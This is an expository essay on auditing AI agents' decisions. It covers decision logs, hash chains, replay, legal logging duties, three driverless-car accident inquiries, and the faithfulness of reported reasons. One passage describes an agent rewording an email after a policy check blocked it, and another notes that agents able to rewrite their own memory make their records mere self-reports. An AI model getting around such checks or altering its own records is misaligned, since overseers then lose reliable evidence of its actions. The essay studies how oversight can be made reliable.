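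The agent also reports its own confidence, but the firm can check it against outcomes over many decisions. In the example, the agent's past predictions at 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time.

External records can reveal errors in internal ones. The firm's log correctly shows that the headline arrived, but the source feed never carried it. The agent's book lists 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement lists 2,800 because the broker filled only part of the second order.

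A reviewer can trace the Day 5 order back to the belief stored in the agent's memory, and from there to the headline. The reviewer can also trace forward from the belief to find both purchases and exclude an unrelated bond trade on Day 4. Without the stored belief, only the agent's rationale would connect the old headline to the purchases.

The quality of this evidence depends on who can write to each record. If the agent can rewrite its own memory, relying on a stored belief also means trusting the agent. Ren and colleagues treat any record the agent can change afterwards as a self-report, however detailed it is.

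The example has no field for the options considered. The robot's options are in its value table, but a language model may never list the alternatives to an order. If it writes such a list on request, that list is also a self-report.

The studies in the survey record less than this. Ren and colleagues checked them for five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and settings, and human intervention. The most complete study recorded three. These results are provisional because one person did the coding, often from summaries.

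### A log written after the update

A log can have every field and still mislead if the program writes it at the wrong moment. Suppose the robot's exploration flag is off and no safety check applies. The robot chooses "go" (value 5.0) over "wait" (4.8), and the trip goes badly. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state comes to only 2. With a step size of 0.5, the learning update moves the entry for "go" halfway to that target:

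$$5.0 + 0.5\,(2 - 5.0) = 3.5$$

| When the program writes the log | Go | Wait | Action taken | Action of highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5.0 | 4.8 | go | go |
| After the update | 3.5 | 4.8 | go | wait |

The robot followed its rule, but the late entry makes it look as if it acted against its own values. This is because the program logged the values the robot had after learning from the decision, instead of the values it used to decide. An investigator reading the entry might suspect a bug in the code that picks the action, or exploration that the robot did not report, and would wrongly reject the report "value".

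A log written after the update can also hide a real error. Suppose a bug makes the robot choose "wait", valued at 4.8, over "go", valued at 5.0. If the target is 6, the update raises "wait" to 5.4, so the log shows the robot choosing the higher-valued action.

Many late entries would look consistent, because the contradiction appears only when an update changes which action ranks highest. With a step size of 0.05, for example, "go" would fall to 4.85 and stay ahead of "wait". Someone who read only a few entries could easily miss the fault.

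The remedy is to copy the values before the robot chooses and add the result later. The program has to copy the values themselves, because if it stores only a pointer to the value table and writes the file at the end of the episode, every entry will show the final values. An investigator who knows that values were logged after the update can sometimes recover the earlier ones. For a logged value of 3.5, if the log also includes the step size of 0.5 and the target of 2, the investigator can calculate that the value before the update was $(3.5 - 0.5 \times 2)/0.5 = 5.0$.

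### Missing entries and missing fields

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how complete a log is. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of required fields present in the entries for those logged actions.

Suppose the robot makes 200 decisions and the log has entries for 190 of them. Coverage is 95%. If 100 entries have all seven fields and the other 90 have only the action and the result, fidelity is

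$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 90 \times \tfrac{2}{7}}{190} \approx 66\%$$

A log needs both high coverage and high fidelity. If it recorded only that each action took place, it would have full coverage but very low fidelity.

Neither measure depends on whether the entries are true. The late log has an entry for every decision and a number in every field, so it scores 100% on both. Fidelity also depends on which fields are required. Nian and colleagues require those needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect, so a log of motor commands might score well without including the values the choice was based on. A builder who wants to check the robot's reports has to add those values to the required fields.

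Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the verdict is undecidable, rather than "complied" or "violated". For example, if the robot's log leaves out the hazard estimate, we can't tell from it whether the robot ever drove when the estimate was above 0.8, however many "go" entries it has.

Logs also need to record failed attempts. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a way around the policy. In a team of agents, the log also has to show who handed off each task. Otherwise, it may show which agent made a harmful call but not which one requested it.

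Measuring a log's coverage requires a count of the actions that is separate from the log. Dayal's *Fifteen properties* describes a property test that compares the two counts. Dayal's program sorts computer alerts and keeps a list of the routing steps it took and a list of audit entries. The test generates alerts and checks that both lists have the same length.

Dayal then added a shortcut that skips the stronger language model when the program has stored enough similar incidents. The test failed on its first run. The testing library shrank the failure to a single alert with three routing steps but only two audit entries. Dayal had added the shortcut to the list of steps but forgotten the matching audit entry, and fixed the problem with one extra line.

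Dayal states the property as one matching entry per step, in the same order, but the published code compares only the lengths of the two lists. It would not catch an entry with the wrong contents or a step missing from both lists. A stronger test would compare each step with its entry, field by field.

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) uses a proof instead of tests to show that the log is complete for a particular agent design. The agents can only propose changes, and a central program accepts or rejects each proposal. Every ruling adds exactly one entry to the log, rejections are recorded with their reasons, and no later step can alter an entry. The proof doesn't cover facts that arrive from outside, such as an identification number that another organization assigns to a security flaw. The surrounding software has to record those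 correctly, so a complete log could still contain a false sensor reading.

### Hash chains

Someone with access to a log could change an entry after an accident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. In the version used by Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, each fingerprint covers the entry's own contents and the fingerprint before it:

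$$h_i = H(c_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $c_i$ is the contents of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $\|$ joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40 from "go" to "wait", its contents no longer match $h_{40}$. If they replace $h_{40}$ as well, $h_{41}$ no longer matches, because the program computed it from the old $h_{40}$. Replacing $h_{41}$ causes the same mismatch at $h_{42}$, and so on to the last entry.

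A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every fingerprint from entry 40 onward, or delete the most recent entries. Detecting this requires someone else to hold a recent fingerprint. Roy and Singh's system periodically posts one to a public blockchain. Digital signatures also help, because outsiders can check them without trusting the system that stores the log. Nian and colleagues place signed records at the top of a four-level integrity scale, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and logs with no protection.

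A chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was logged. If the robot's program wrongly logs 3.5 for "go" after the update, every fingerprint will still match, and the chain will show only that nobody has changed the number since.

This kind of protection adds little delay. The tool Aegis checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes signed, chained records. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply.

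Showing people a decision trail can also increase their trust. Among 45 participants in Roy and Singh's user study, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5 when a trail was available. The study did not test whether people could tell a correct trail from a false one, and a log written after the decision might have reassured them just as much.

### Replaying a decision

The robot's decisions are simple to replay. An auditor loads the stored registers, runs the branch code and compares the resulting action with the logged one. If the exploration flag was on, the log must also contain the random seed or the number drawn. A replay from the late log would choose "wait" instead of the logged action. This mismatch would reveal a problem, but not whether it was in the log or in the robot.

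Language models are harder to replay because their replies vary. Ren and colleagues cite a study that reran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. The study's most advanced models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were almost perfectly repeatable but were right only 20% to 42% of the time, so a repeatable decision may still be wrong.

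If an agent repeats a decision 80% of the time, about one replay in five will differ from the log even though nothing is wrong. An auditor should therefore replay the decision several times and report how often the action recurs. A mismatch could also come from a changed input or a new version of the model, since vendors sometimes update hosted models without notice. To separate these causes, the log must record the exact version and settings, and the vendor must keep the old version available.

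An auditor can avoid the randomness in the model's replies by feeding recorded replies back into the surrounding program, much as a unit test uses canned replies. This checks whether the program handled the replies correctly, for example by blocking an order above the limit, but it can't show why the model gave them.

### Re-deriving the choice from the record

An auditor can apply an agent's stated rule to the recorded options without access to the agent. The robot's rule gives "go" when applied to the log written before the update, which matches the action the robot took.

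In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested whether a decision record is enough to reproduce the choice it describes. The prototype chooses among several ways to carry out a request. It removes candidates that break a policy, ranks the rest, selects the top one and stores a record of the decision. Using only that record, Chernov picked the top-ranked candidate that had passed the policy. This matched the prototype's actual choice in 10 of 10 decisions.

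Chernov also compared these records with an ordinary admission log, which notes whether a system accepted or refused each proposal. The decision records contained answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions. The admission log contained answers to only two of them, whether the system admitted the request and why it refused a proposal. It could not show what else was available, because the system received only one proposal at a time.

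The ten matches are limited evidence. Chernov ran the test on his own prototype, and even ten independent successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. In the one record that the paper prints in full, a policy had already eliminated one of the two candidates, so there was only one left to rank.

That record was also incomplete by Chernov's own definition, which lists seven items. It included the candidates, the rejected alternative with its cause, and the score. It only partly covered the request, the policy versions and the plan, and it omitted the context in which the prototype made the decision. The choice could still be re-derived, so passing this test doesn't show that a record is complete.

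Re-deriving a choice from the logged scores does not check the scores themselves. If the program computed a score wrongly and logged it, the re-derived choice will still match the recorded one. If the scores were logged late, after the agent had updated them, the log fails this check only if the update changed their ranking.

The method also needs a known rule. Nobody can write down the rule a language model used to pick one stock over another, so an auditor of the trading agent can re-derive only the steps carried out by ordinary code, such as the check against the 3,000-share limit.

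### Legal duties and expert guidance

The logging duty for high-risk systems in Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, postponed the duties for such systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from another law firm, gives the new dates:

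- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate

Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Ren and colleagues note that algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties may not apply directly to an agent like the one in their example.

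Article 12 requires a record of events but not of reasons. The record should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation.

US rules for securities brokers are stricter about later changes to electronic records. A broker must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate the original. But Ren and colleagues point out that neither these rules nor the AI Act settles whether an agent's prompts, retrieved context, memory changes and reasoning count as records a firm must keep.

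Guidance from an international group of experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 includes auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. This principle requires that authorized people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The guidance advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, including how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

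Unlike Article 12, this guidance calls for reasons, but it has no legal force. Some reasons are also hard to record. Software can log that the trading agent retrieved its belief about Nvidia before the order, but the log can show whether the belief influenced the order only through the agent's own account. Neither Article 12 nor the Singapore principle sets a test for whether that account is true.

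## What recorded variables showed after two driverless-car accidents

After an accident, investigators can use a decision log to work out what a car's software registered and which rule it then followed. Inquiries into two driverless-car accidents published enough detail for readers to trace this sequence step by step. Both cars used learned components to identify and track nearby objects, and written rules for braking and stopping.

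### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The entries below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

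| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Object class | Predicted path of the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
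| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | along the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as static by default, without having measured that the woman was standing still. If the class stayed the same for a moment, the software could use her movement again, but it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Its predictions therefore switched between a static object and one moving along a lane, and neither had her crossing in front of the car.

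At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible. A written rule then suppressed braking for one second so the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After that second, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. The rule for that case was to sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

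The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of change in deceleration of 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. With these figures and the logged speeds, we can estimate when the car lost its chance to stop. At 2.5 seconds, it was about 48 meters from the point of impact and traveling at 19.9 m/s. Its speed would have fallen to 15.0 m/s over the first 26 meters of braking, and it would then have needed

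$$\frac{15.0^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16 \text{ meters}$$

to stop. That makes 42 meters in total, so it could still have stopped within its limits if it had predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds, it had only about 22 meters left. Braking at once, as hard as the limits allowed, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes, but they suggest that the wrong predictions mattered more than the one-second delay.

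Before the software detected an emergency, the car had already begun to slow for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan generated 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who read only the speeds in the log could mistake this for an early reaction to the woman.

### Causes outside the Tempe log

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The evidence came from a camera facing her, not from the software's variables. She looked down for 5 seconds, starting 6 seconds before the impact. The software did not alert her when it began suppressing the brakes. The investigators concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

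The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing causes. Investigators had to learn about these from the company's procedures and practices. The woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was also switched off, by design, whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed perfect sensors.

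Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and no longer suppressed braking, but it also had other changes, so the replay can't show how much difference any single change made. A replay that changed only the rule about earlier positions would have been a better test of that rule's effect.

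### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) contains two reports the company commissioned: a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of what Cruise told officials.

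Exponent found that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was also the last moment at which braking could have prevented it. The dragging had a separate explanation:

1. To decide where an impact had occurred, the software looked up the position it had last tracked for the object. The pedestrian was mostly hidden from the car's laser sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The tracked position was wrong, and the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
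2. A written rule set the response. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact counted as less severe, so the car had to pull over to the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in that lane. However, its map had the edge of the lane mislabeled, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.
4. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car drove on with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.
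5. The left rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

So the car stopped because of a supposed fault, not because it had recognized a person. It briefly detected her legs while she was underneath it but never classified or tracked them.

As in Tempe, the software had trouble keeping a stable class for the pedestrian. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging, because the rule for responding to a collision treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person. Changing the class from "unknown" to "pedestrian" would have made no difference, but changing the impact from "side" to "front" would have led to an emergency stop. Investigators had to know which variables the rule used to tell which recorded error mattered.

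Exponent's engineers inspected the car and went through its recordings frame by frame, but they relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. Cruise also blacked out parts of the published analysis as confidential, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning.

### What Cruise told regulators

Regulators could use the data only if they received it. Cruise dealt mainly with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what happened from more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former employees and contractors.

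| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 3, 3:45 a.m. | A Cruise director tells colleagues that the car moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath |
| October 3, 10:30 a.m. | Cruise meets NHTSA and does not mention the dragging |
| October 3, 11:30 a.m. | Cruise meets the DMV and does not mention the dragging |
| October 3, 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
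| October 3, 2:37 p.m. | Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omits the dragging |
| October 10 | The second written report omits it and says there are no updates |
| October 13 | Cruise uploads the full video for the DMV |
| October 24 | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| November 3 | The third written report says the car pulled the pedestrian forward |

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings on October 3. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to answer any questions. At the NHTSA meeting, the connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video after the first impact and never resumed it.

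The DMV maintained that the video it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said Cruise had played the full version. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may well have kept officials from seeing the dragging; nobody from Cruise told them about it.

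The law firm found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, among other failings. However, its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

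Even the full video could not show why the car had moved. When officials asked why on October 16, Cruise answered, according to its own notes, that the collision had triggered a maneuver to pull over. That was true, but it left out the software's mistake about where the impact had occurred. The officials would have needed the internal variables, or someone willing to explain them, to find that mistake.

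In the Tempe inquiry, Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data and a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators compared Uber's record of the car's motion with data from the Volvo's own modules, and the two agreed. But this check covered only the car's motion, so the evidence for how the system classified objects came from Uber alone.

### What the variables could and could not explain

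Investigators could use these logs because engineers had given the variables fixed meanings, unlike the numbers MuZero plans with. Written rules used the categories "bicycle" and "side impact", so an investigator could look up what the software would do in each case.

The logs recorded what the learned components output but not what in their training had led to it. The NTSB attributed the Tempe car's failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to a design that did not consider people crossing away from crosswalks. That doesn't explain why the classification changed from "other" to "bicycle" at one moment and back about a second later. The bicycle she was pushing may have played a part. Engineers could test this by removing the bicycle from the recorded sensor data, running the same software again and seeing whether the classifications changed.

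Two accident reports can't show how often logs are misleading. Investigators examined these logs closely because someone had been killed or badly hurt, and they had video and physical evidence to compare them with. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If the software often reclassified objects on those trips without causing harm, reclassification would be a poor warning sign, even if it played a clear role in the Tempe accident. In other accidents, a false log entry may have led investigators to a convincing but wrong explanation, and the published report would not reveal the error. Estimating how often logs are misleading would require a random sample of logged decisions, including uneventful ones, and an independent record to check them against.

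### A school bus in Austin, January 2026

A more recent NTSB inquiry uses a recorded exchange between a car's software and a remote assistant. In Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and its software prompted the assistant, who was in Michigan, to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No". According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

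The recorded question points to the assistant's wrong answer as the explanation. It makes it unlikely that the software had failed to recognize the bus, although the video alone might suggest that. It doesn't show why the software needed to send the question, or whether it would have waited if nobody had replied.

One wrong answer also can't explain the wider pattern of illegal passes. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In November 2026, federal regulators were still investigating whether the software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

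## When a reported reason is a faithful explanation

A report can name a variable that the software recorded and still not explain the action. For example, how the Cruise car's software classified the pedestrian had no effect on whether the car drove on.

When a report names a register, calling it faithful could mean at least four things:

- Reading: the program read the register on the branch it took.
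- Difference: another value of the register, with everything else held fixed, would have changed the action.
- Sufficiency: the register's value was enough by itself to produce the action.
- Prediction: the report lets a reader predict what the agent will do in new cases.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes how researchers already use versions of the difference, sufficiency and prediction tests on programs that process language. They erase the words ranked most important in an explanation and check whether the decision changes, or keep only those words and check whether it stays the same. They also give people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the decision. A report can pass some of these tests and fail others.

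### Two ways to recharge

The corrected delivery robot checks the hazard estimate, then the battery, then the exploration flag, and uses the value table last. If the estimate is 0.3, the battery is at 15 and the flag is off, the robot recharges and reports "battery".

If "go" has the highest value, the report passes the reading test, because the program took the battery branch. It also passes the difference test, since with 80 in the battery register the robot would have driven on. (The tester has to pick a value on the other side of the limit. Changing 15 to 16 would show nothing.)

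The result of the sufficiency test depends on what the tester allows to vary. With a hazard estimate of 0.9, the robot would have waited, so a battery level of 15 is not always enough. It is enough if the estimate stays at 0.3 and only the flag and the values change. The result of the prediction test depends on what the reader knows. A reader given only the word "battery" can't tell whether the robot would recharge at 25 without also knowing the limit of 20.

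The low hazard estimate also passes the reading and difference tests, because the program checked it first and the robot would have waited if it had been high. The battery explains why the robot recharged instead of driving, and the low estimate explains why it recharged instead of waiting. A report that names one register usually explains why the robot chose its action over only one of the alternatives.

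Now suppose "recharge" has the highest value, perhaps because a charging point lies on the route. The program takes the same branch and prints the same report.

| | "Go" has the highest value | "Recharge" has the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Battery 15 | recharges, reports "battery" | recharges, reports "battery" |
| Battery 100 | drives, reports "value" | recharges, reports "value" |

In the right-hand column, the report accurately describes the branch the agent took, but a full battery would have changed only the report, not the action. The action is overdetermined, meaning that either the low battery or the learned values alone would have produced it.

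A tester who changes one register at a time will miss that the robot's action depends on both the battery level and the value of "go". Raising the battery level alone leaves the action the same, and so does giving "go" the highest value alone, because the battery check comes first. The tester might conclude that neither mattered, but changing both makes the robot drive. If one new value for each register is enough, testing every pair takes 6 experiments for four registers and 4,950 for a hundred.

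The reading test can single out the battery only because the program consists of branches. A neural network usually adds up many influences instead. Suppose a learned policy recharges whenever a total exceeds 1, and a low battery and a nearby charging point each add 1.5 to that total. The policy reads both, and either is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. Since the policy has no branch that reads one and skips the other, a complete report has to name both.

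### Having a reason and acting because of it

Philosophers face a similar problem in explaining people's actions, because a person can have a reason to do something without doing it for that reason. For example, someone may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, but go for a run only because a friend asked. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the best account of this difference is that people act for a reason when that reason causes the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and his article did most to reverse that consensus.

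Davidson also thought people can be wrong about which of two motives made them act. His example is a man who poisons another, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way.

The robot with two grounds for recharging resembles these cases. On a causal view, "battery" is the right report because the battery check produced the action. The robot would have recharged without it, so a cause can fail the difference test. The parallel is limited because Davidson's reasons pair a belief with a favorable attitude, such as a desire, while a battery register holds only a number.

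*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that Davidson's account can't explain why a person acts on one reason rather than another unless it adds that some reasons are stronger motives than others. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can add the same idea, so the cases don't favor Davidson. The order of the robot's checks determines which consideration it acts on, and anyone can read that order in the code. We have no comparable way to read the strength of a person's motives or of the influences inside a large network.

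Davidson later described a problem that he despaired of solving. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but they weren't his reason for letting go, because they caused it in the wrong way.

Suppose a weak battery leaves the robot's distance sensor short of power, so the hazard estimate jumps to 0.9 and the robot waits. Charging the battery would have changed the action, but setting the battery register to 80 would not have, because the program never read that register. A tester therefore has to specify whether the difference test changes the charge itself or the register value.

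A reported reason can be faithful without being a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. Faithfulness concerns only what guided the action. If the robot turns back at 15 when its last delivery is one stretch away, the decision may be poor, but the report "battery" can still be faithful.

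### Explanations that predict but don't describe

An explanation can also predict decisions well while naming variables that the program never used. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a second model built to explain the first could match most of its predictions while wrongly attributing them to race. Rudin argues that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simpler model that included race to analyze COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts.

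In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) discusses a system in which one model learns to choose actions and another learns to describe the strategy. The second model trains on human players' explanations, so it learns to produce what a person would have said. Lipton points out that its explanations may not describe the agent's decisions faithfully, even if they seem plausible.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would do better at their task, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

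Rudin's remedy is to stop explaining opaque models after the fact and to use models that people can read. Her argument is that an explanation which matched the original model completely would be that model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She gives an example of a readable model, which a learning program produced from data on one Florida county and which was about as accurate there as COMPAS, with its more than 130 inputs. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these rules applies, checking them in order:

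1. The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
3. The person has more than three prior offenses.

A one-line report can be misleading even for this model. For a man of 19 with five prior offenses, the age rule applies, so a report of "age and sex" correctly names the branch taken. But he would have received the same prediction at 40 because of his record, so the decision is overdetermined, like the robot's. Rudin's case for readable models still holds, because the faithful explanation is the whole list, and anyone who has it can work out which rule applied and what the model would have predicted at 40.

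Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be readable, or transparent: a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training method comes with guarantees about how it behaves. A person could realistically work through the robot's four checks, but not a value table with 100,000 entries. Lipton argues that a long list of rules can be less transparent than a small neural network.

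Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that gives more weight to some words than to others. Researchers had treated those weights as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### A register with the wrong name

Suppose a learned component computes the robot's hazard estimate from camera images. During training, most hazards were roadworks and ambulances with bright lamps, and the component learned to base its estimate on brightness. On an empty street in low sun, the estimate is 0.9. The robot waits and reports "hazard".

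The report passes three of the tests. The program read the register, a lower value would have changed the action, and a value above 0.8 is enough by itself to cause the action, since the hazard check comes first. But a reader who takes the word literally will expect the robot to stop for an unlit dumpster across a dark street. In that case the estimate is 0.1, so the robot drives. If the report had used the word "brightness", the reader could have predicted both actions.

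The report identifies the right register but describes it wrongly. Davidson noted that a causal statement can be true but useless for prediction. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a disaster reported on page 13 of Wednesday's. It is then true that the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody could forecast a disaster from page numbers. Similarly, it is true that the robot's register called "hazard" exceeded 0.8, but false that there was a hazard.

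Experiments on the register can't show that its name is wrong, because they would give the same results if the builder had called it "brightness" or "register 2". Measuring real danger can expose a wrong name if the measurements include scenes where danger and brightness don't coincide.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found signs of this problem in networks that identify birds (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). They used several methods to estimate which parts of a photograph influenced each named register. None of these methods linked "leg color" to the bird's leg, and "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird. The researchers caution that the methods may be unsuitable for such networks.

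### When a labeled register carries more than its label

Those bird networks are concept bottleneck models, which engineers design so that every decision passes through named variables. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network that predicts the severity of arthritis from X-rays. One part turns the X-ray into values for concepts that people have labeled, such as bone spurs, and a second part predicts severity from those values alone. The concept values are the closest thing in a neural network to decision registers, and a report that lists them seems faithful by construction.

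The objection is that a register can hold more information than its label suggests. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one concept register each and compared their predictions of severity with predictions made from the concept's true value. If the register held only the concept, the model's predictions should have been no more accurate. But when both parts of the network trained together, the models' typical error was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictions from the true values. The extra accuracy must have come from other information about severity that training had put into the register, an effect researchers call leakage.

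Training the two parts separately does not always prevent leakage, even though the first part is then trained only to predict the concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with two registers, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the right value for both registers was always "no". A second network then used the two registers to predict whether each digit was odd or even. Without leakage it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

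This was possible because each register held a probability instead of a yes or no. One digit might get 0.02 for "is a 4" and another 0.001. Both mean "no", but the difference reflects how much the image resembles a 4. The second network used these small differences to infer roughly what kind of digit the image showed.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding unlabeled registers to absorb the extra information and removing correlations between registers, but neither stopped the leakage. Rounding every register to yes or no helps more. The robot's hazard branch effectively does this, because it checks only whether the estimate is above 0.8. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no values but still occurs. Although each value carries little information, ten of them have 1,024 possible combinations, which leaves room for leakage.

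A leaky register carries information beyond the concept it is named for. It may follow that concept well, unlike the misnamed hazard register, which follows brightness instead of danger. Leakage can still mislead a reader. A doctor who reads "bone spurs: 0.7" may take this as a 70% chance of bone spurs, when part of the number encodes other features of the X-ray. Leakage also complicates the difference test. A tester who sets the register to 1 both asserts the concept and erases whatever else the old number carried, so either could change the prediction.

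### Replies to the leakage objection

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a 2026 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If nobody labeled "scales", for example, a model restricted to the other labels may be unable to recognize reptiles. The paper defines leakage as benign if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the register that an intervention changes.

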